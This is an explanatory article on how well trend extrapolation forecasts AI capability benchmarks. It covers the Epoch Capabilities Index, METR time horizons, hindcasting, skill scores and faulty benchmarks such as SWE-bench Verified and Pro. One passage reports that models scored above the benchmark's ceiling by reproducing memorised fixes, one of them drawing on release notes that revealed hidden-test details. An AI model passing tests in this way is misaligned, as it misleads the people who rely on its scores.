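# How well trend extrapolation forecasts AI capability benchmarks

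## What is being forecast, and by which methods

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a series from its own past values by extending a fitted line, curve or pattern. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on it because the field regularly produces new measurements of what its models can do, and nobody has a theory good enough to derive next year's results from first principles. Forecasters usually look for a regularity in the best results of the past few years and assume it will continue.

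Most of those numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers, so that developers can run different models on the same test. The tasks vary enormously in how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes one that takes three seconds, identifying which of four files is a shell script, and another that takes eight hours, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

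Scores also depend on the scoring rule, and the same model would score higher under a more lenient one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes two strict rules. On a legal benchmark, a submission with an invented citation scores zero on the main measure, however good the rest of it is. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the reported figure counts only questions that the model answered correctly on all five attempts.

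### Percentages, indices and task lengths

The simplest series is a percentage score on a single benchmark. FrontierSWE v2, for example, tests how well a model completes long coding tasks on its own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on it in November 2026, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). Such scores cannot exceed 100%, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the real range is often narrower. Blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

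A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates good models from better ones. This can happen quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Anyone extrapolating a single benchmark therefore has only a short series of scores.

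A composite index gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues built the statistical model behind it, which gives each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, the expected score is 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once (in the original paper, 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks). An old model and a new one can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of overlapping results connects them. The fit does not use release dates, so the roughly straight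 rise of capability over time is a result of the fit rather than an assumption built into it.

The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The last record in Epoch AI's table of model releases, which runs into August 2026, is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. The title and summary of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) indicate that two newer models had moved to the top of the index by November.

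The remaining kind of series has a natural unit, which is time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It says nothing about how long the model itself runs. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on every task, and fitted

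p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the typical time of the people who succeeded, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take β = 1 with natural logarithms. The model then succeeds on half the tasks of length h, on a third of those twice as long, and on 80% of those a quarter as long. That is close to what METR found in practice, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

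GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure, which suggests that the measurement problem remains.

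Equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, even though hours look like a more solid unit than index points. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in the series can therefore come from how difficulty varies across the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models.

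None of these series measures usefulness at work. Hong tested the two models at the top of the ECI on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and neither met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. He may well be right, but a trend could forecast a benchmark perfectly and still be a poor guide to usefulness at work. The benchmark forecasts are the part that can be checked most directly.

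### How a frontier series is built

Forecasters usually extrapolate a frontier series, which is the best score reached by any model up to each date. They build it by sorting models by release date and keeping only those that score higher than every earlier model. They seldom extrapolate the scores of all models, because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and an average over the mixture would reflect product decisions as much as progress.

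A frontier series tracks the best score among all models released so far, so it cannot fall, and a bad year appears as a plateau. A rise alone is therefore weak evidence of anything, and the useful information is how fast the series rises.

There are few data points for fitting these trends. In Epoch AI's table, "reasoning" models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) set thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026, while more than a hundred other models released in that period set none. The time between records and the size of the gains both vary widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead 104 days after o1 and lost it 16 days later. o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3. Before reasoning models, GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. METR's original trend was based on just 12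 frontier models over six years.

Each record is also an estimate. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the previous record of 161.7, so the model may not have set a new record. Taking the maximum of noisy scores favours models that scored high by chance, which raises the frontier a little. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old values can shift slightly.

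The forecaster also has to choose which models to include. Epoch fits one frontier to reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, and another to all other models, which rises 6 points a year.

### The methods

The most common method is to fit a straight line, y = a + bt, to the series and extend it. If the series seems to grow by a constant percentage each year rather than a constant amount, the forecaster fits the line to the logarithms instead, which gives an exponential forecast with a constant doubling time. For example, Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Whether a trend is linear or exponential depends partly on the units. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 ECI points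 a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, so a linear trend in the ECI and an exponential trend in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

An S-curve adds an upper limit. The logistic version is y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the limit, k sets how fast the curve rises, and t₀ is the date at which it reaches half of L. Well before t₀ the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Around t₀ it looks like a straight line, and after that it flattens. For a percentage score, the forecaster can set L at 100, or slightly lower to allow for faulty questions. The ECI and the time horizon have no obvious L, so the forecaster must estimate it from the data, usually before the series has begun to flatten.

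Methods based on self-similarity instead assume that short stretches of a series resemble long ones after rescaling. The forecaster finds an earlier episode with a shape like that of the recent data, such as a slow start followed by a surge, rescales it in time and height until it fits, and uses what came next in that episode as the forecast. The forecast depends on which episode the forecaster chooses, and flexible enough rescaling will make many episodes look alike.

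Cycle methods assume that a pattern repeats at a fixed or steadily changing interval. A simple version adds a wave to a linear trend, y = a + bt + A sin(2πt/P + φ), and requires estimating the period P, amplitude A and starting phase φ as well as the line. It would fit a field that alternates between breakthroughs and consolidation. Telling a real cycle from a coincidence takes several complete repetitions, and a frontier series with a dozen points may not contain that many.

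A two-step forecast extrapolates an intermediate measure of capability, such as the ECI, and then uses a second fitted relationship to convert the result into the quantity being forecast. For a benchmark score, the second relationship is the logistic curve that links capability to that benchmark. For time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where h is the time horizon and C is capability in their original units. Their capability frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into a time horizon 7.6 times longer each year.

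The first step can use a long series even when the target benchmark is new, but the forecast then includes errors from both steps. An error of 0.1 in C, about two months of progress, changes the predicted time horizon by around 45%. The same error changes a predicted percentage score a lot if the model is on the steep middle of the curve, but only a little if it is near the top.

### Fitting the past and predicting the future

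A good fit to past scores does little to show which curve will forecast well. In an invented example, the best score on a benchmark is 20, 23, 27, 31 and 36% in five successive years. The table gives four least-squares fits to these scores. The exponential is fitted to their logarithms, and each S-curve to the log-odds of the score as a share of that curve's ceiling. One S-curve has a ceiling of 100% and the other 60%, as if two-fifths of the tasks were faulty or out of reach.

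| Year | Actual | Line | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 23 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 31 | 31.4 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| 5 | 36 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| 6 | | 39.4 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 39.3 |
| 8 | | 47.4 | 56.0 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| 10 | | 55.4 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 51.0 |
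| 13 | | 67.4 | 117.1 | 73.8 | 55.7 |

Every curve passes within about 0.6 points of every observation. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the standard error of a score around 30% is between 4 and 5 points, so the first five years of scores are not enough to choose between the curves. The choice barely matters a year ahead, when the forecasts differ by 2.4 points, but by year 13 they differ by 61 points. The exponential curve fits the past scores most closely, yet it ends at an impossible score of 117%.

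Fitting past data is easy, and each extra parameter makes it easier, so a method has to be judged out-of-sample, on data that played no part in choosing or fitting it. One way to do this is a hindcast, which uses only data up to some past date and compares the forecast with what followed. The other is an ex-ante forecast, published before anyone knew the outcome. Ex-ante forecasts are harder to manipulate, but Sarma and colleagues found that forecasting of general AI still has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its methods are.

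Even an accurate forecast may show little skill. If a series rises by about 14 points every year, predicting another 14 takes no special insight. Methods are therefore compared with a baseline, usually "no change" or "the average past change continues", and a skill score measures the share of the baseline's error that the method removes. For a series that can only rise, "no change" is easy to beat. The average-change baseline, which is itself a simple trend extrapolation, is much harder to beat.

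How far ahead a forecast reaches, called its horizon, also matters, as the table suggests. This is unrelated to METR's time horizon. Each method should therefore be judged on whether it has predicted data that wasn't used to fit it, by how much it beat a simple baseline, and how far ahead it did so.

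## How forecasting skill is tested

A hindcast can make a useless method look skilful if the method is compared only with a weak baseline, or if it inadvertently uses information from after the forecast date. Testing AI forecasts is also difficult because the data series are short and the benchmarks sometimes turn out to be faulty.

### Running a hindcast

The forecaster chooses an origin, the last date whose data the method may use. They fit the method to the data up to that date, forecast one or more later values, and record each forecast's error. Then they move the origin forward by one period, refit the method with the new observation included, and repeat until the data run out. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this rolling-origin evaluation. Using a single origin is quicker, but Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns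 that one outlier or sudden shift in level can then make a poor method beat a better one.

As the origin moves, the forecaster can keep all the earlier data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest observation each time a new one arrives (a rolling window). Most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially when a series is short, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025). This favors the expanding window for AI benchmarks, whose series are short, but old data can mislead if the process has changed. Someone who thinks reasoning models started a new trend in 2024 has good reason to leave out the years before, even though that leaves very little data to fit.

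An invented index has the values 100, 108, 118, 125, 136, 144, 154 and 161 in eight successive half-years. The method being tested forecasts the next value by adding the latest gain to the current value. At the first origin, period 4, the latest gain was 7 points, so the forecast for period 5 is 132. The actual value is 136, so the error is 4. At the next origin, period 5, the latest gain was 11, so the forecast for period 6 is 147. The table shows all four forecasts, with absolute errors in brackets, alongside those of two baselines.

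| Period | Actual | Latest gain repeats | No change | Average gain so far continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 136 | 132 (4) | 125 (11) | 133.3 (2.7) |
| 6 | 144 | 147 (3) | 136 (8) | 145.0 (1.0) |
| 7 | 154 | 152 (2) | 144 (10) | 152.8 (1.2) |
| 8 | 161 | 164 (3) | 154 (7) | 163.0 (2.0) |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.7 |

### Errors, baselines and skill

The bottom row is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction. With n forecasts, actual values y and forecasts ŷ, it is

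MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y_t − ŷ_t|

The skill score compares that error with a baseline's:

skill = 1 − MAE(method) / MAE(baseline)

The latest-gain method has a skill of 1 − 3.0/9.0 = 0.67 against "no change", so it removes two-thirds of that baseline's error. Its skill against "the average gain continues" is 1 − 3.0/1.7, or about −0.75, so using the average of all the gains would have been much more accurate than using only the latest one. Both scores are correct for the same four forecasts, but beating "no change" shows very little on a series that keeps rising. A least-squares line, refitted at each origin, does beat the stricter average-gain baseline, with an MAE of 1.1 on this series and a skill of 0.33.

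In other settings, a "no change" forecast is hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series is a random walk without drift, meaning each step is random noise around zero, no method can do better than repeating the last value, and any apparent improvement is luck. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye, because a plot of one-step "no change" forecasts looks like a close match when it is only the actual series shifted by one period.

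A forecasting method's measured skill depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open-source models on 12 sets of dated questions and tried to predict each model's accuracy on the next period's questions. With yearly steps, repeating the latest score gave a mean absolute error about a third lower than averaging all past scores. A new method could therefore show a skill of 0.33 against the historical average while being no better than repeating the latest score. Their models stayed fixed while the questions got newer, whereas the models in a frontier series improve, so the sensitivity to the baseline carries over to such a series but the figures do not.

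MAE is in the units of the series, so it cannot compare forecasts of an index in points with forecasts of a time horizon in minutes. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) gets around this by dividing the MAE by the average one-period change in the T observations of the training data:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − 1)) × Σ |y_t − y_(t−1)| ], summing from t = 2 to T

In the example, the first four observations rise by 8, 10 and 7 points, an average of 8.33, so the latest-gain method has a MASE of 3.0/8.33 = 0.36. A value below 1 means that the method's errors are smaller than those of one-step "no change" forecasts in the training data, so for a series that always rises, MASE has the same weakness as skill against "no change". MASE also penalizes longer-range forecasts more heavily, because its denominator reflects forecasts only one step ahead. A "no change" forecast from period 4 to period 8 misses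 by 36 points, which gives a MASE of 4.3. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend using the same number of steps in the numerator and denominator.

### Intervals and whole distributions

A forecaster who gives a range should also face a test of the range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals:

coverage = (1/n) × (number of times that lower_t ≤ y_t ≤ upper_t)

About 80% of outcomes should fall within 80% forecast intervals. In practice, intervals are often too narrow, partly because forecasters derive them from how closely the curve fits past data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites several studies that found this, and checks its own intervals against hindcast errors instead.

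Coverage is hard to interpret in small samples. Suppose the forecaster in the example gives 80% intervals that extend 3.5 points on either side of each forecast. Three of the four outcomes fall inside, so coverage is 75%, close to the intended 80%. But intervals that contain only half of all outcomes in the long run would still contain at least three out of four 31% of the time. Coverage also doesn't measure precision, so a forecaster can reach 100% by making the intervals very wide.

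A proper score deals with the second problem by grading the entire forecast distribution. "Proper" means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. One widely used example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with the R package scoringRules*, write in two equivalent ways:

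CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y was z or lower and 0 otherwise. X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The version with draws, which is easier to picture, takes the average distance between a draw and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which gives the forecaster credit for expressing uncertainty. A lower CRPS is better, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error.

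The forecast for period 5 was 132, and the outcome was 136. If the forecast is expressed as a bell curve centred on 132, its CRPS is 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1, 2.9 with 2, 2.4 with 5, and 5.0 with 20. The best (lowest) score goes to the forecast whose stated uncertainty is closest to the actual miss of 4. The logarithmic score, −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density, is also proper but penalises overconfidence far more heavily. It is 2.8 for a standard deviation of 5 and 8.9 for a standard deviation of 1. In a short AI series, one surprising model release could determine which forecasting method ranks best under the log score, so the CRPS is usually the safer choice unless the forecast's users especially need to avoid being confidently wrong.

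### Choosing the scale

All of these scores depend on the scale of the numbers. METR's time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours, so on the raw scale a one-hour error on a recent model far outweighs any error on the earliest ones. Even over just five periods, if a series doubles every period and each forecast is 25% too low, the last forecast contributes 52% of the total absolute error.

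On a log scale, the error is ln(y) − ln(ŷ), which depends only on the ratio of the actual value y to the forecast ŷ. Forecasting one hour when the answer is two therefore counts the same as forecasting ten hours when the answer is twenty. Constant percentage growth also becomes a straight line, so the average-change baseline assumes that the average growth rate continues. This is the fair comparison for a quantity that grows exponentially, because almost any exponential forecast would easily beat a baseline that adds a fixed number of minutes each year.

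Percentage scores have the opposite problem, because they run out of room. Going from 98% to 99% halves the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, yet both are one point. A rising straight line will also pass 100% sooner or later, and the top of a symmetric interval will get there earlier still. The usual remedy is the logit, or log-odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

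On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. A forecast of 95% with an interval of 0.8 logits on either side converts to a range of 89.5% to 97.7%, which stays below 100% and sensibly extends further below the forecast than above it.

The logit exaggerates small differences in score near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark with 500 questions, one extra correct answer moves the logit by 0.008 for a model at 50%, but by 0.7 for a model at 99.6%, so a single badly written question can look like rapid progress. If some questions have no attainable answer, the highest attainable score L is below 100%, and the forecaster should use ln(p / (L − p)) instead, which requires knowing L.

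### How the future leaks into the past

A hindcast is fair only if the forecaster could have made the same forecast at the time. Using information that was unavailable then is look-ahead bias, which is often easy to miss. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of smoothing or normalising an entire series before splitting it into training and test data, which lets later values affect earlier ones.

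Past values of composite indices such as the ECI can change. Epoch AI refits old ECI values as new results arrive, so a forecaster who downloads the current index, cuts it off at the end of 2024 and forecasts 2025 is using 2024 values that nobody had in 2024. These revisions may be small, but they can still matter because many of the gains between records are also small. A clean test uses a copy of the index saved at the origin date and specifies in advance whether the first published value or the latest revision will count as the outcome.

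Hindsight can also enter through the choice of method. Fitting one line to the years before reasoning models and another to the years after may describe the past well, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have known that a break would come that September. In a fair hindcast, the method has to detect the break using only the data available at each forecast date, which will usually mean detecting it late. Trying many methods and keeping the best performer can also exaggerate forecasting skill. If 20 methods have no skill and each independently has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

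The choice of series also affects a hindcast's results. Farmer and Lafond, who hindcast technology costs, began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They said they wanted to study improving technologies, but a forecaster working early in the period would not have known which ones to leave out. AI charts are filtered in a similar but less visible way. People keep plotting the benchmarks on which scores kept rising and drop those that stalled or that developers stopped reporting. A hindcast on the remaining benchmarks will favour methods that predict continued improvement.

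Forecasts that overlap in time also make the sample look larger than it is. In the invented series, predicting every later period from each of the four origins would give ten forecasts, but only four new observations to check them against. A surprise in period 6 would affect six of the ten. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 overlapping forecasts from 53 series, most of them short. To judge how much evidence these forecasts provided, they simulated many artificial datasets with the same lengths as the real ones, ran the same hindcast on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. The comparison is fair because the artificial forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones.

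### When the benchmark itself is at fault

Everything so far assumes that a score means the same thing when a forecast is made and when its outcome is measured. That assumption failed badly for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python software. A model passes a problem if its code change passes hidden tests. The benchmark's scores became standard in announcements of new models.

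Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents its own runs, records a major upgrade of tools, environments and token limits in February 2026. The upgrade raised scores significantly, and Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Joining the old scores to the new ones would show a jump that did not come from better models. Differences in the task set had less effect. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems and found that leaving out the rest would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that CAIS also had to fix faults in its testing framework before it could rely on its results on SWE-bench Pro, the successor benchmark.

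Faulty problems in the benchmark turned out to be a bigger worry. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which a forecaster could easily have read as the top of an S-curve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. For instance, some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected working code.

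About 82 problems are faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If no model could pass the faulty problems, the maximum score would be about 84%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to it.

Models could score above that ceiling, though, because they had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned release notes that revealed a detail the hidden tests required. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from certain problems. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and nobody can separate the two effects for each past model. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended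 SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best model scored 80.3%, which is about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks have no known faults, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that incomplete fixes pass, so errors in this benchmark, too, can make scores either too high or too low.

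OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so an outside audit would be welcome, but the examples it published are specific enough to check. Past scores are hard for a forecaster to correct, because rescoring old models on only the sound problems would remove the faulty tests but not the effect of memorised answers. Publishing a forecast in advance does not help either, since a forecast could have predicted the 2026 SWE-bench Verified score correctly and still been quite wrong about coding ability.

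### How much a handful of outcomes can prove

METR's series runs from 2019 to 2026, so a forecaster who needs two years of data for the first fit can test about five separate one-year forecasts or two separate two-year forecasts.

Pooling many benchmarks adds less information than their number suggests, because the same few model releases affect scores on all of them. If every pair of n forecast errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging the errors is as informative as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent benchmarks.

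The standard way to ask whether one method really beats another is the Diebold–Mariano test, named after two econometricians. For each outcome, the forecaster takes the difference d between the two methods' errors and computes

DM = d̄ / √(V / n)

where d̄ is the average difference and V is the variance of the differences. (For forecasts that overlap, V must also include the covariances between neighbouring differences, which a short series can barely estimate.) With many forecasts, a value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the methods were equally good. With only four, the usual small-sample correction raises the threshold to 3.2, so the average advantage has to be at least 1.6 times the standard deviation of the differences.

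In the invented series, the latest-gain method did worse than the average-gain baseline by 1.3, 2.0, 0.8 and 1.0 points, which gives a DM value of 4.9 and clearly passes the test. If progress then nearly stops and the index reaches only 162 in period 9, both methods forecast too much, but the baseline misses by 1.7 points more. The DM value for all five forecasts drops to 1.1, far below the threshold of 2.8. The test assumes that the differences keep behaving as they have so far, and four or five observations cannot show whether they do. Failing the test also proves little, because with so few outcomes even a considerably better method will often fail.

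## Exponential trends in technology costs and performance

Researchers have tested exponential trends far more thoroughly on technology costs than on anything in AI. The idea goes back to Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the broader sense used here, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. It doesn't hold for every technology. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost per watt of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. They wanted to know how far a forecaster can trust such a trend once it has appeared.

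### Two models of the same trend

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost and μ its drift, the average change in y per year. The usual way to fit Moore's law is a regression on time:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The two models differ in how a shock affects later forecasts. Suppose a shortage of materials pushes a steadily falling cost 20% above its trend line. In the regression, the shock e_t affects only that year, so the forecast for the next year returns to the line. In the random walk, the higher cost becomes the new starting point, so every later forecast is also 20% above the line.

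*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used regression to forecast the cost of solar power. Its data ended in 2009, after several years in which expensive materials had raised that cost. Because the forecast followed the long-run trend line, it began with a sharp drop from the last observed cost.

For the random walk, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. This equals (y_t − y_(t−m))/m, so it depends only on the first and last values in the window. The forecast τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift, which is the "average past change continues" baseline on a log scale. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast more accurately on average than the regression, especially at short horizons. METR's original doubling time for AI came from a regression on time.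 If shocks to AI progress accumulate, the interval from such a regression will usually be too narrow.

### How the errors grow

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome splits the error into two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

The first part comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. If each yearly shock has standard deviation K, the average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ turns this into K²τ²/m. The rest of the error is the sum of τ new shocks, with variance K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

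variance of the error = K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m

At short horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. When the horizon τ is longer than the m years of past changes used to estimate the drift, error in that estimate contributes more. With five past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, but 20 years ahead the shock term is 20 and the drift term is 80. More history shrinks only the drift term, τ²/m, so even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would face errors that grow with the square root of the horizon.

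The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. If those changes happened to vary unusually little, the estimate K̂ is too low and the real errors will tend to be larger than K̂ implies. The error divided by K√A has a normal distribution, but dividing by K̂√A adds the uncertainty in K̂. Since (m − 1)K̂²/K² has a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, the resulting ratio follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast for m = 5 and 2.09 for m = 20, compared with 1.96 under a normal distribution.

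Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 a year and noise K of 0.24. Over five years the drift lowers y by 2.5, so the median forecast is e^(−2.5), or 8% of today's cost. With m = 5, A is 10, and the 95% interval extends 2.78 × 0.24 × √10 = 2.11 on either side in logs. That is a factor of about 8, so the interval runs from 1% to 67% of today's cost. With m = 20 and the same noise estimate, A falls to 6.25 and the factor to about 3.5, which gives a range from 2% to 29%. Most of this narrowing comes from knowing the noise better, since the factor would fall only from 4.4 to 3.2 for a forecaster who already knew K.

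The table applies the formula to four technologies, again five years ahead. Its skill columns compare the expected squared error with that of a "no change" forecast, which is μ²τ² + K²τ. (The series for DNA sequencing had only 13 years of data, so its m = 20 figures are hypothetical.)

| Technology | Drift | Noise | 95% factor, m = 5 | 95% factor, m = 20 | Skill, m = 5 | Skill, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
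| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.52 | 0.05 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | about 1,500 | 77 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Aluminium has the narrowest intervals in the table, but with five past changes its trend forecast is less accurate than assuming no change. Under this model, the trend forecast is more accurate only if m, the number of past changes, is larger than (K/μ)², which is about 2 for solar modules and 16 for aluminium. A real but slow trend can therefore be useless to a forecaster with only a few years of data.

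### What thousands of hindcasts found

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond had to compare forecast errors across technologies as different as beer and disk drives. They divided each error by K̂√A because, under the model, this ratio follows the same t distribution for every technology and horizon. They could then pool all 6,391 hindcasts for the 53 technologies they kept. They set m = 5 at every origin and forecast up to 20 years ahead. A real forecaster would normally use more history, but many of the series were only 10 to 20 years long, and a short window left more years for testing.

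The errors grew with the horizon roughly as A predicts. Farmer and Lafond saw no strong support for long memory, in which distant shocks remain correlated and errors grow even faster. But the average squared error was about twice what the plain random walk implies, far more than chance could explain in their simulated datasets.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year of unusually fast progress to follow another. Some of this autocorrelation may come from the data, since many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates correlation between successive changes. Farmer and Lafond replaced each shock with v_t + θv_(t−1), so that part of the previous year's shock carries over. With θ = 0.63, successive changes have a correlation of 0.45. The simulated errors then agreed well with the real ones from three to 20 years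 ahead and were slightly too small at one and two years. The pooled errors also passed a test against the predicted distribution.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The values of θ measured on the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed the same test. The larger value may compensate for other problems, such as trends that changed speed, and Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, a single value for all technologies corrected the size of the errors across most of the 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed. Using 0.63 would widen the transistor interval with m = 20 from a factor of 3.5 to about 5. It does little to improve the cost forecast itself, because allowing for autocorrelation there reduced the errors by only a few percent.

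Errors also fell as the window length m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as the model predicts if each technology's drift and noise stay constant. For AI, this is a mild argument against discarding the data from before reasoning models.

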